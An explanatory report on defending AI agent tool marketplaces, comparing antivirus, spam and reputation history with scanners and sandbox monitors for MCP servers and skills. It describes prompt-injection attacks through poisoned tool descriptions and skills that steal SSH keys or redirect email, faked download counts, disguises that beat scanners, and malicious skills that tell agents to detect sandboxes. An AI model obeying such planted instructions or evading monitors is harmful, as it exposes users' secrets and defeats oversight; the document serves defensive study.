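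Many publishers also had little history to judge, since at least half of the 2,392 had only one skill in the sample. Symantec had little information about individual files too, but it could look at what else was on the same machines, which a marketplace that only counts downloads can't do.

MCP clients could supply better information by reporting which tools their users have connected and for how long. But a list of someone's tools may reveal private information, such as their bank or their employer's software. CAMP reduced this problem by classifying most downloads inside the browser. An MCP client could likewise keep a local list of well-established servers and ask the registry only about the others.

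### How easily can someone fake popularity?

Download counts have been easy to fake. In an early test on ClawHub, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly raised the count of his own skill to more than 4,000. He told The Stack that the site didn't limit requests or check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly.

By March 2026, ClawHub had both protections on its normal download route, but the security company Silverfort found another route that had neither and still increased the download counter. *Hijacking trust* (2026) describes how Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars that also sent the user's name and network domain to the company. ClawHub did not identify the skill as malicious. Silverfort then requested more than 20,000 fake downloads, which put the skill at the top of its category.

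Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. The experiment had no comparison skill with a real download count, so it doesn't show exactly how much the fake downloads contributed. But a new skill from an unknown publisher would normally attract few users. Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked Silverfort's and explained that it had the highest score, which partly depended on downloads. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

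A fix like that doesn't solve the general problem, because attackers can also generate real downloads. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes the npm package ambar-src, whose publishers uploaded more than 700 versions. Each new version generated traffic that npm counted as downloads, and the total passed 50,000 within three days. The publishers added the malicious code after uploading hundreds of harmless versions. Another operation faked hundreds of millions of npm downloads, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), which cites a six-month investigation by JFrog.

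Written ratings may be no better. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains and collecting feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined its use on three blockchains. On one, 76 reviewers had left 29,444 ratings, about 387 each. A single person could easily control 76 accounts, though this doesn't prove fraud. The study also found no significant correlation between the scores that the same agents received on different blockchains, which is hard to explain if the scores measured quality.

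Registries could make reputation harder to fake by giving less weight to unfamiliar users. Google discarded requests to CAMP that didn't seem to come from ordinary people, partly by limiting how many it accepted from one address. In Polonium, a fake machine would have needed a convincing score, and even then it would have had little influence on any file's score. A tool registry could count established accounts that keep using a tool for a month, rather than raw downloads. An attacker could still create or buy such accounts, but that would take longer and cost more than requesting the same file 20,000 times.

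### What happens to honest newcomers?

A registry also has to decide how much to trust somebody with no history. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a marketplace with this problem. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among the last ten. A dishonest seller who controls several identities drops any whose score falls below 0.3 and replaces it with a new one, which starts at 0.8, so a bad reputation barely hurts the seller. If new identities started at 0.3, the seller would gain nothing by switching, but an honest newcomer would look as untrustworthy as somebody who had just cheated several customers.

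CAMP's policy was strict. Chrome could warn that a small developer's new program wasn't commonly downloaded, and the warning itself would discourage downloads. The developer could avoid this by getting a trusted signature. Of the sites with files that CAMP called unknown on one day, 74% no longer appeared in its requests the next day, which suggests that many were malicious and had moved on. Another 8% went from unknown to clean within ten days. Rajab and colleagues checked the busiest of those by hand and found that almost all were actually dangerous. That supports the strict policy for busy sites, but it is little evidence about developers with a handful of users.

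The same policy would be harder to apply to agent tools, because so many publishers are new. If most tools carried an "unknown" warning, users would learn to ignore it. A registry could have people vet every publisher instead, which would make fake identities much less useful. But *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for agent marketplaces, points out that human reviewers can't keep up as the number of services grows, and that vetting makes everyone depend on one authority's judgement.

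A better compromise would be to let people use new tools with fewer privileges. A client could keep an unknown server's descriptions out of any session that also has access to email or private files. This would have prevented the second attack in Invariant Labs' demonstration, in which a calculator's description redirected emails sent through another server. It wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed access to email to work.

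Registries and clients can also delay new versions, even from trusted publishers. Waiting a day before installing updates would have avoided the malicious versions of axios. A day wouldn't have been enough for postmark-mcp, because OSV's entry appeared nine days after the malicious version. A delay protects people only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime, and a remote server may not have a new version to delay.

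## Does watching behaviour work better than reading the artifact?

Watching behaviour works better against disguised attacks, because a disguise changes how an attack looks but not what it does. It works less well when the harmful action doesn't happen during the test, or looks the same as a harmless one. Tool descriptions are hard to test this way because a description does nothing until an agent acts on it, and some of the harm it can cause is just bad advice.

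### The same request can be harmless or harmful

The case for watching behaviour is easiest to see with ordinary programs. To read a file, change a setting or open a network connection, a program has to send a request to the operating system. A 2002 article from Symantec points out that a virus's instructions can be rearranged in trillions of ways, but that the virus must eventually make a well-defined request. Software that intercepts all such requests can block the harmful ones, however well the virus hides its code.

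Cohen had raised the main objection in 1984. A virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs, so the defender has to define legitimate use and find a way to detect the difference. Cohen's example was a compiler, which translates source code into runnable programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits Cohen's definition of a virus, but it does this only when somebody gives it particular source code. To decide whether one run of the compiler is an attack, a detector has to judge that source code. The detector is then judging by appearance again, and Cohen had shown that no procedure can do that perfectly.

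An agent is more like this compiler than like an ordinary program. It routinely reads files and sends messages because users ask it to. Opening a private key may be an attack or a normal part of the job, depending on whether the request came from the user or from a tool description. A monitor that records only the file access doesn't capture where the request came from.

Cohen suggested tolerating some errors and reporting events that are rare in normal use. He added that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay within it.

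### Behaviour blockers and endpoint detection

The products that intercepted these requests were called behaviour blockers, and the Symantec article describes two kinds. A policy-based blocker enforces rules that an administrator chooses, such as whether a small program on a web page may delete files. These rules are easy to understand, but they block harmless programs as well as malicious ones. An expert-based blocker looks for combinations of actions typical of malware. For example, if most malware changes the computer's startup settings before touching system files, the blocker can deny access to system files only to programs that have just changed those settings.

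Both kinds of blocker have to let a malicious program start running, and it may do some damage before it does anything the blocker can detect. Trojan horses (harmful programs that pose as useful ones) were the hardest to stop because they had no characteristic behaviour. A graphics program that opens spreadsheets is odd, but many legitimate programs do odd things. AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security* lists encryption programs and system-restore functions as examples of software that an overly sensitive blocker may label as malware.

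According to the Symantec article, behaviour blockers had only limited success with companies. It lists false alarms first among the reasons, then the work of managing the products, the slowdown they caused, and the fact that some guarded against threats that barely existed. O'Reilly's *Problems with Host Intrusion Prevention*, which uses another name for this kind of software, also says typical products raised far too many false alarms and people found the pop-ups annoying.

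Asking the user may not have added much protection anyway. *Pop-up warnings ineffective?* (Martin, 2008) describes an experiment in which psychologists at North Carolina State University tested how 42 students responded to four pop-up windows. The students, who had been told to rate medical web pages for clutter as a cover story, mostly tried to get rid of the pop-ups as soon as possible without reading them. The experiment didn't use a real behaviour blocker, and people may take more care with their own computers. But an agent that asks its user to approve every tool call could easily have the same problem.

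Antivirus companies kept the technique but made it less visible. O'Reilly says almost all antivirus products include it, sometimes under a bland name such as "heuristic detection". In the 2010s, many businesses also bought endpoint detection and response systems, which record what programs do on each computer and send the records to a central service. Security staff investigate the alerts, so other employees don't have to answer pop-ups. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time but doesn't necessarily interrupt anyone else's work. However, an attack may be over by the time somebody looks at the alert.

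### Code that an analyser can't work out

Researchers also found that reading a program more cleverly wasn't enough. By the mid-2000s, some experimental detectors analysed what code meant instead of matching fixed byte patterns. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested how an attacker might defeat these detectors (*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, 2007).

Programs contain many fixed numbers, such as the address of the next instruction to run. Moser and colleagues replaced these numbers with calculations that always produce the right value but are hard to work out without running the program. One version uses the same kind of logical puzzle as Spinellis's proof. The program puts random true and false values into a formula that no combination can satisfy, so the result is always false, which the program uses as a 0. To be certain of the 0 in advance, an analyser would have to solve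 the puzzle.

The researchers disguised three worms that four commercial scanners could all detect. Kaspersky and Ikarus then detected none of them. McAfee and AntiVir still detected two each, but only because their signatures relied partly on a few bytes of data that an attacker could also change. A research detector that looked for programs copying themselves to another location missed all three. In tests on ordinary Linux programs, the simpler version of the disguise more than tripled the size of the code. Demanding programs also ran about 50% slower, though this would matter little to malware authors because their code runs on other people's computers.

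Moser and colleagues concluded that defenders should run programs as well as read them, because most disguises of this kind stop working once the code runs. A tool description contains no code to disguise, but its effect depends on how an agent responds, which is also hard to predict from the text. The most direct way to find out is to give the description to an agent.

### Planting fake secrets in a sandbox

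Ji and colleagues did this for skills. Their SkillCloak program had got disguised skills past all eight scanners they tested, so in July 2026 they also presented SkillDetonate, a detector that ignores how a skill looks. It works as follows:

1. An agent runs the skill in an isolated container. In the experiments, the agent was OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.
2. If anything in the container tries to read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, it receives a numbered marker instead of a secret.
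3. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records what each process reads, writes and sends. If a process reads marked data, the monitor treats every file that the process later writes as marked too.
4. If the skill creates a new file of instructions, the agent receives those instructions and follows them in the same session.
5. SkillDetonate reports the skill if marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list. It also reports skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

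Encrypting the stolen data doesn't help the attacker, because the monitor follows the data from file to file without needing to recognise it. The markers also solve a problem specific to agents, which is that a secret is hard to trace through a language model that may reword it. If a marker appears in something the agent writes, it must have come from the sensitive file.

The same method should work on the poisoned calculator from Invariant Labs' demonstration. The agent would read a marker in place of the SSH key and pass it to the tool in the sidenote parameter, and the wording of the tool's description wouldn't affect detection. But the detector would have to treat the calculator's own server as an unapproved destination. If it approved every server the user had connected, it would miss the theft.

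Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a benchmark of skills with injected malicious instructions. They compared it with Cisco's skill scanner and with a plain agent that they simply asked whether each skill was malicious:

| | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks caught | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| Obfuscated attacks caught | 96.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
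| Packed attacks caught | 95.3% | 24.0% | 78.7% |
| Attacks altered by VulMask caught | 89.3% | 84.7% | 38.0% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 2.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Time per skill | 153 seconds | 21 seconds | 38 seconds |

The paper's abstract gives SkillDetonate's detection rate as 97%, the average of the first three rows. With VulMask included, the average is 94.8%. Since the researchers didn't design SkillDetonate with VulMask in mind, its 89.3% detection rate there may be the best guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar disguise. According to the introduction, SkillDetonate also detected 31% more attacks than the best static scanner and 62% more than the plain agent, but those numbers appear to be the two competitors' own average detection rates over the first three rows. The actual leads are about 66 and 35 percentage points.

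The 2% false positive rate is less certain than the detection rates, because it is based on three wrong verdicts on 150 harmless samples, which were 50 skills in three forms each. When the researchers switched off the tracing of marked data, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks (95.8%) but flagged 16% of the harmless skills. Tracing therefore partly answers Cohen's objection, since it separates skills that only use a sensitive file from skills that send its contents to a stranger. Without step 4, SkillDetonate caught only 30% of the packed attacks.

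Attackers may find ways to evade the tracing. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) warn in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* that this kind of analysis is quite robust for detecting attacks on honest software but faces several difficulties when the software itself may be malicious. A malicious program can reveal a secret without copying it, for example by choosing between two innocent-looking actions depending on the secret's contents. A marker that doesn't look like a real key could also let the program detect that it is in a sandbox.

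### Attacks that never happen in the test

Of the real malicious skills mentioned earlier, Cisco's scanner caught more than SkillDetonate when the skills were undisguised (98.6% against 87.6%). The comparison may overstate SkillDetonate's detection rate, because Ji and colleagues left out 81 of the 703 real skills they started with, whose attacks they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its rate would have been about 78%.

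Most of its misses happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. Other attacks needed a live server, an API key or an account that the sandbox didn't provide, and a few skills ran past the 15-minute limit.

A more cautious agent can be a worse detector. Refusing to steal a key protects the agent's own user, but in a sandbox the refusal makes the skill look clean, and another user's agent may obey the same instruction. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent to follow every instruction while in the sandbox. They also expect malicious skills to include instructions for the agent to check whether it is in a sandbox, much as malware checks for one.

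Tool descriptions would make this problem worse. A skill usually describes a procedure, so a tester knows roughly what to run. But a poisoned tool description may affect the agent only when the user makes a particular request, perhaps one that involves a different tool. The tester would have to try many requests, with several other tools connected, and ideally with each model that customers use.

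Running everything is also slow. At 153 seconds each, the 35,878 skills in VirusTotal's earlier analysis would take one machine about 64 days, compared with about nine days for Cisco's scanner. A marketplace could manage to run each skill once, but it would need 64 machines to repeat the runs daily. It could save time by running only new and changed skills, but it would then miss attacks that depend on outside content.

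### What runtime evidence adds to reading

Truong-Le and colleagues avoided part of the problem with cautious agents by treating refusals as evidence. In their November 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.8 tried out each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. They told it to skip anything harmful and record what it skipped. A skipped instruction counted against the skill if it came from the skill itself, but it counted less than an action the monitor had observed.

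The researchers then tested a second system, built on Qwen models, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. They ran it four times with different evidence and compared the results by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Evidence in addition to the skill's contents | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| Static findings | 0.35 | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
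| Runtime evidence | 0.79 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.85 | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

The static findings came from 58,674 pattern rules. With only these findings, the system labelled far too few skills malicious, perhaps because it treated the absence of a serious match as evidence that a skill was safe. Combined with runtime evidence, the static findings helped the system catch five more malicious skills with no additional false alarms.

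Runtime evidence clearly helped, but running the skills may not have been the reason. Claude Opus 4.8 read each skill to try it out, and its remarks about what it refused to do became part of the evidence. Claude is probably a better judge of malicious instructions than the Qwen models that made the final decision, so some of the improvement may have come from adding a second, stronger reader. The researchers could have checked this by asking Claude to judge the skills without running them. They also ran each skill only once, and none of the skills had been adapted to evade their system.

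One of the false alarms shows how Cohen's objection applies to skills. A skill called research-lookup told users to install a vendor's software by downloading a script and running it immediately, and it sent an API key to the service that required the key. Malware also does both. The system labelled the installation command a benign setup step, with 100% confidence, but also listed it as evidence of remote code execution, with 92% confidence. It ultimately classified the skill as malware.

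### System records against a metadata scanner

The most direct comparison for tool metadata comes from *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which recorded 4,047 agent sessions. Each record contains the tool list the server sent, the agent's transcript, and a log of system calls (the requests programs make to the operating system).

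In part of the study, they altered 31 real MCP servers to carry out attacks. They ran Cisco's MCP scanner on the tool lists from 1,871 sessions, using its YARA rules without a language model, and compared it with detectors that judged the recorded sessions:

| Detector | Evidence | Successful attacks flagged | Other sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool list | 15.9% | 16.3% |
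| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | All three records | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| TabPFN (a pretrained model for tabular data) | All three records | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 80B with 14 examples | All three records | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | System calls | 98.1% | 2.6% |

The scanner did no better than guessing, for two main reasons. Its rules match particular phrases, and many of the poisoned descriptions used different ones. Also, 52 of the 82 malicious alterations changed only what the server did and left the tool list unchanged, so no metadata scanner could have detected them.

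The comparison is unfair to the scanner in several ways. The scanner produces its result before anyone uses the tool, while the other detectors run after the session is over. The trained detectors had also learned from sessions with the same kinds of attack. And the "other sessions" include some in which the agent loaded a malicious server but the attack didn't take effect. If the scanner correctly flagged a poisoned description in such a session, that counted as a false positive.

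The best detector's result may also depend partly on the test setup. The attacks sent stolen data to internet addresses reserved for documentation, which real attackers wouldn't use, and the Llama model could see them. In a separate test, King and colleagues tried the Llama model on types of attack that were missing from its training. Given one attack and one other session, it gave the attack the higher score about 92% of the time. When they hid the addresses and the names of temporary files and retrained the model, this fell to 76%.

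Falco, a widely used open-source server monitor, flagged every session in the study, so its alerts couldn't distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones. Its default rules treat starting a command shell, opening a file that might hold credentials, or creating a hidden file as suspicious. The agent, which ran in Claude Code, did all three during normal work. A company that already monitors its servers can't assume that the same alerts will be useful for its agents.

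### Harm that leaves no system trace

System calls were best at exposing what the agent never saw. When a tampered server secretly copied credentials into a log file, detectors that used only system calls gave the attack the higher score about 98% of the time, compared with 59% for detectors that used only the tool list and transcript. King and colleagues found the reverse for attacks that planted misleading references in documents the agent retrieved. These attacks changed little except the text the agent worked with, and the system-call detectors gave them the higher score only 70% of the time, compared with 91% for the others.

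The redirected emails in Invariant Labs' second experiment would be similarly hard to find in a system log. The agent used the trusted email server in the usual way, and only the recipient was wrong. A monitor would need to compare the address in the tool call with the user's request. That comparison would catch the attack even if the monitor didn't recognise the malicious description behind it.

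Some harm doesn't show up in the tool calls either. Suppose a travel tool's description tells the agent that one hotel chain is the safest choice for families. The agent makes the same searches and reads the same results as before, but recommends that chain. King and colleagues included 29 sessions in which an attacker had manipulated the agent's preferences. Detection didn't work well with system calls alone (about 70%) or with the tool list and transcript alone (about 69%), but combining them raised the figure to 83%.

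A tester could check for this kind of steering by giving an agent the same requests with and without the suspicious sentence and counting how often it recommends the hotel chain. If the chain's share rose from 30% to 80%, about a dozen runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the change. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,400 runs of each, and even that small a rise could be worth a lot of money to the chain. The count also wouldn't show whether the steering was dishonest, because a booking tool published by the chain itself would naturally recommend its own hotels. A reviewer would still have to read the description and check who wrote it.

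## What did false alarms and profits do to these contests?

False alarms limited how aggressively antivirus programs and spam filters could block, and profits determined how much blocking attackers could tolerate. Attacks are rare among agent tools, so a scanner that looks fairly accurate in a test can raise dozens of false alarms for each attack it catches. Even a scanner that stops most attacks may not discourage attackers if each attempt costs them almost nothing. Spammers could tolerate filters blocking huge numbers of their messages, but losing the bank accounts that took their customers' money hurt them much more.

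### Why most alarms can be wrong

The share of a scanner's alarms that are right depends on its recall (R), its false positive rate (F) and the base rate (b):

share of alarms that are right = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

If attacks are rare, b is small and 1 − b is close to 1, so even a modest false positive rate makes the second part of the denominator much larger than the first. Truong-Le and colleagues provide figures for the formula. They tested their own system and three open-source scanners, one of them in two versions, on the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The last three columns of the table apply their results to a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious.

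| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged in the test | Harmless skills flagged in the test | Attacks caught in 10,000 skills | False alarms in 10,000 skills | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's skill scanner, default | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 | 91 | 5,445 | 1.6% |
| Cisco's skill scanner with a language model | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 | 85 | 6,600 | 1.3% |
| Public YARA rules | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 | 91 | 8,085 | 1.1% |
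| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 | 33 | 2,805 | 1.1% |
| The researchers' own system | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 85 | 825 | 9.3% |

Someone picking skills at random would be right 1% of the time, so an alarm from any existing scanner is barely more informative than a random pick. The researchers' own system does much better, but about ten of every eleven of its alarms would still be wrong.

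The rarer malicious skills are, the lower the false positive rate a marketplace can tolerate. Suppose a marketplace wants at least half its alarms to be right, and its scanner catches 91% of attacks. If one skill in ten is malicious, the scanner can flag up to 10% of the harmless ones. That limit falls to 0.9% if one in 100 is malicious, and to 0.09% if one in 1,000 is.

A test with 60 harmless skills is far too small to measure rates that low. Five false alarms in 60 are consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 18%, or between 360 and 1,790 false alarms in the imaginary marketplace. Even a scanner that flagged none of the 60 could have a true false-alarm rate of 5%. A tester would need to scan about 3,000 harmless skills with no false alarms to show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

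The results for Cisco's default scanner also depend on the researchers' decision to treat a skill as malicious if the scanner raised even one alert, the setting that had worked best on a separate set of skills. Requiring more alerts wouldn't necessarily help. The YARA rules raised an average of 106 alerts on harmless skills and 60 on malicious ones, perhaps because the harmless skills contained more material for the rules to match. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since two-thirds of the skills counted as harmless in the full collection came from a public list that the researchers hadn't checked for attacks.

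### The same scanner can have very different false alarm rates

Results from one test are often a poor guide to results on the next. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), a scanner called SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the collections they had reserved for testing, it caught 25.3% of the malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones.

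The harmless skills explain much of the difference. SkillFortify's developers generated theirs to contain nothing malicious, and they acknowledge that real skills would be a harder test because many run other programs and use the network.

Skills that need a password or an API key are especially prone to false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for researchers. The library's published scan lists 988 findings for 163 skills. Eleven skills had at least one critical finding, and eight of those declared that they needed a credential. The library's maintainers had already identified this pattern as a systematic false alarm, in which the scanner flags a skill for reading its own key and using it to call its own service. They were judging their own work, but they also recorded one finding from a similar rule as a real problem and fixed it.

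Lower false alarm rates are possible. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that its scanner, also called SkillGate, flagged 17 of 1,500 harmless skill files (1.1%), while two others, SkillScanner and ClawVet, flagged 17.4% and 50.4%. At SkillGate's rate, the imaginary marketplace would have about 112 false alarms. The paper also separately counts the harmless files that a scanner rates as severe enough to block outright, which is useful because a wrongful block is a bigger problem for a skill's author than a wrong warning.

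The same arithmetic applies to tool descriptions, but the measured rates may differ. A description has no scripts or installation commands to set off false alarms. But the simple phrase-matching scanner described earlier still flagged 7.2% of harmless tool descriptions, and it caught only 44% of the attacks. If one description in 1,000 were malicious, scanning 10,000 descriptions would catch four or five of the ten attacks and raise about 720 false alarms.

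### What marketplaces do with thousands of alarms

Real marketplaces already have alarms on this scale. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a static scanner on 67,453 skills. At least one of the three raised a concern about 35,600 skills, more than half of the total, but all three agreed on only 468. *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern with five scanners and 27,111 skills from another marketplace:

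| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

A marketplace could reduce its alarms by acting only when several scanners agree. Requiring two of the five to agree would cut the number of flagged skills from 8,402 to 2,370. But an attack that only one scanner detects would then get through. The scanners may also disagree for good reasons, because they look for different things.

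ClawHub relies mostly on warnings. In the data that *After the Party* (2026) examined, ClawHub's language-model scanner had rated 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious". At least one scanner had flagged 39% of the listings, and users who see warnings that often have little reason to take any one seriously.

### What false alarms cost antivirus companies and email users

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an antivirus update that mistook svchost.exe, a core Windows file, for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. According to Microsoft (2010), the program quarantined the file on Windows XP computers and made them restart repeatedly. Prince (2010) reported in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* that several hospital emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries, and that police and fire departments in Kentucky also had problems.

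DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that the central program businesses used to distribute antivirus updates appeared to have spread the bad one faster. The program couldn't deliver the correction, because the affected computers had lost their network connections. McAfee estimated that the mistake affected less than 0.5% of its business customers, according to Silicon UK's *McAfee Update Breaks Windows XP Systems*.

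In a test that counts files, this single false positive would hardly have changed the program's score. It did so much damage because thousands of computers had the same file and couldn't work without it. Tests of tool scanners could also understate the damage if they count a tool with a million users the same as one with three. Developers could run every new rule on the most widely used tools before releasing it. A wrongly blocked tool description should at least be easier to restore, since the computer would still start and connect to the network.

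Spam filters were designed to let some spam through to avoid losing legitimate mail. Sahami and colleagues' filter classified a message as junk only if its estimated probability of being junk was at least 99.9%, a cutoff that makes sense if losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as receiving a junk one.

Missing an attack can do far more harm with a tool scanner than with a spam filter, because a poisoned description can expose a private key, while a spam message wastes a few seconds. Based on the figures in the first table, Cisco's default scanner would raise 60 false alarms for each attack it caught. Blocking everything it flagged would be worthwhile if a missed attack did more than 60 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked skill. The ratio for the researchers' own system is about ten.

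A company whose agents can access customer data might well accept a ratio of 60, especially if it needs only a few skills and can have someone check them. A marketplace couldn't accept that ratio, because it would have to block more than half of its honest developers' skills. So it makes sense for a company to use a stricter setting than the marketplace it downloads from.

### How spammers made money from one sale in 12 million messages

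Filters made spamming less efficient, but spammers could compensate by sending more. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how few sales a spam campaign needed. The researchers studied Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam. Storm's operators passed orders to these computers through intermediary machines, and the researchers ran eight of these machines. They changed the links in some of the outgoing spam so that anyone who clicked would reach a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded visits but didn't collect payment details, and the researchers counted a sale when somebody reached the purchase page.

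Over 26 days, they followed a campaign through these stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |

The 28 sales work out to one for every 12.4 million messages and would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. Scaling up, they estimated that the whole campaign could earn about $3.5 million a year at the same rate. They warn against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, and an estimate based on so few sales could easily be far off.

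Sending spam through somebody else's network reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages. A spammer who kept about half the revenue, with the pharmacy taking the rest, earned about $4 per million messages and would have lost heavily by paying that price. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. An extra million messages cost them almost nothing, so if a better filter blocked half of the messages that had been getting through, they could send twice as many.

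Filtering is seriously limited as a way to end spam, because it protects only the people who use it and the spammer loses only the messages it blocks. Filters still made spamming more expensive, and Kanich and colleagues thought the profit margin might be thin enough for new defences to threaten it.

### Why banks were a better target

A shop advertised through spam also needed a domain name, a web server, a supplier and a way to accept credit cards. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The card transactions showed which banks handled the sellers' money.

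Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and one of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, accounted for over 60%. Almost 40% of the domains were registered through a single company, but spammers could switch to another company and buy new domains in bulk for under a dollar each. Arranging a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks, and few banks were willing to serve such risky customers.

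Pressure on the banks also affected every sale, because a shop that can't take cards loses the sale however the customer found it. When a filter stops one message, by contrast, the spammer can still profit from another that gets through.

Brand owners and the card networks soon tried this. A brand owner would buy something from a counterfeit shop, identify the bank from the transaction, and complain to Visa or MasterCard. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that the bank then had to investigate. If it didn't contest the complaint, it had to prevent further such sales or face escalating fines.

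McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed the results by continuing to buy from 40 sales programs over two years. A seller's account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. They then compared what happened after such an account disappeared with what happened after sellers stopped using an account for other reasons:

| What the seller did next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
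|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Completed no further sales to the researchers | 18% | 21% |

Most sellers therefore survived a complaint, but it could cost them money. Banks often withheld 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months as insurance, and a seller forced to leave could lose more than $1 million. Sellers of pirated software did worst, because one brand owner pursued every new account they opened. Six of their 16 accounts with complaints led to no further successful purchases, and one participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programs had closed. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the brand owners chose which sellers to pursue.

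The sellers adapted here too. Some dropped only the complaining company's products. Others disguised pharmacy sales as groceries or cosmetics in the card records. Sellers also tried to identify the investigators' test purchases, for example by phoning new customers or asking for a driving licence. After one pharmacy program began asking for identification, a person who advertised for it said that only about 10% of orders were being completed. According to McCoy (2016), the processors that served such sellers later built their own filters for test purchases and shared blacklists.

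This reversed the usual roles. The investigators were now probing, and the sellers were running the filter and losing real customers to false alarms.

### What attackers can earn from agent tools

Attackers' earnings from agent tools are far less clear than what Storm's operators made. The skills Unit 42 reported suggest that attackers make money from commissions, pooled cryptocurrency and stolen data.

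Pressure on payments would work best against something like money-radar. The companies that pay its commissions could cancel them, and its publisher would earn nothing however many agents used the skill. Cryptocurrency sent straight to a wallet doesn't go through a merchant's bank, so complaining to Visa wouldn't stop it. Someone who steals passwords may never ask the victim for money. The buyer of the stolen data might pay through a service that could refuse the transaction, but finding that service would be harder for investigators than making a test purchase from an online pharmacy.

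Each attempt costs an attacker little. Publishing in the official MCP registry requires only a free GitHub account. The expired domains that OX Security found cost $4 to $12 a year, and language models in the MalTool study wrote harmful functions for a few cents each. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and a scanner catches 90% of them. An attacker would need ten attempts on average to get one through, for $100. If the scanner caught 99%, the cost would rise to $1,000, which could still be much less than a company's cloud passwords are worth.

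A marketplace could raise that cost directly by asking new publishers for a deposit, much as banks kept back part of a risky seller's revenue. With a $500 deposit and a scanner that catches 90% of attempts, an attacker would forfeit $4,500 on average before getting one through. But many honest publishers are hobbyists who might not pay $500 to give away a tool. The marketplace would also have to check every alarm before keeping a deposit, or most of the deposits it kept would belong to innocent people.

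### Who pays for each scan?

When a marketplace scans every submission, an attacker can keep revising and resubmitting a poisoned description until it passes, and the marketplace pays for each scan. The marketplace usually earns nothing directly from a free skill, so it has a reason to keep scans cheap.

The final stage of Truong-Le and colleagues' more accurate system took an average of 156 seconds per skill on eight A100 data-centre GPUs, so checking 10,000 skills one at a time would take 18 days. These figures exclude the sandbox runs with Claude Opus 4.8.

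Reviewers' time may cost more than the computing. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the 5,536 from Cisco's default scanner would take about 920 hours, or 23 weeks of full-time work. The 910 from the researchers' system would take about 150 hours, or roughly four weeks. A marketplace that reviews its alarms could therefore save money by paying for a more expensive scanner, but one that passes them on to users has no such incentive.

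Small language models can save money, but they can also be less accurate. For the version of Cisco's scanner with a language model, the researchers used Qwen3:8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. This version flagged more harmless skills than the default version and missed more malicious ones, though the model may not account for the whole difference because the two versions used different rules for reaching a verdict. In one case, the model classified a malicious skill as safe even though the scanner had reported several medium-severity problems.

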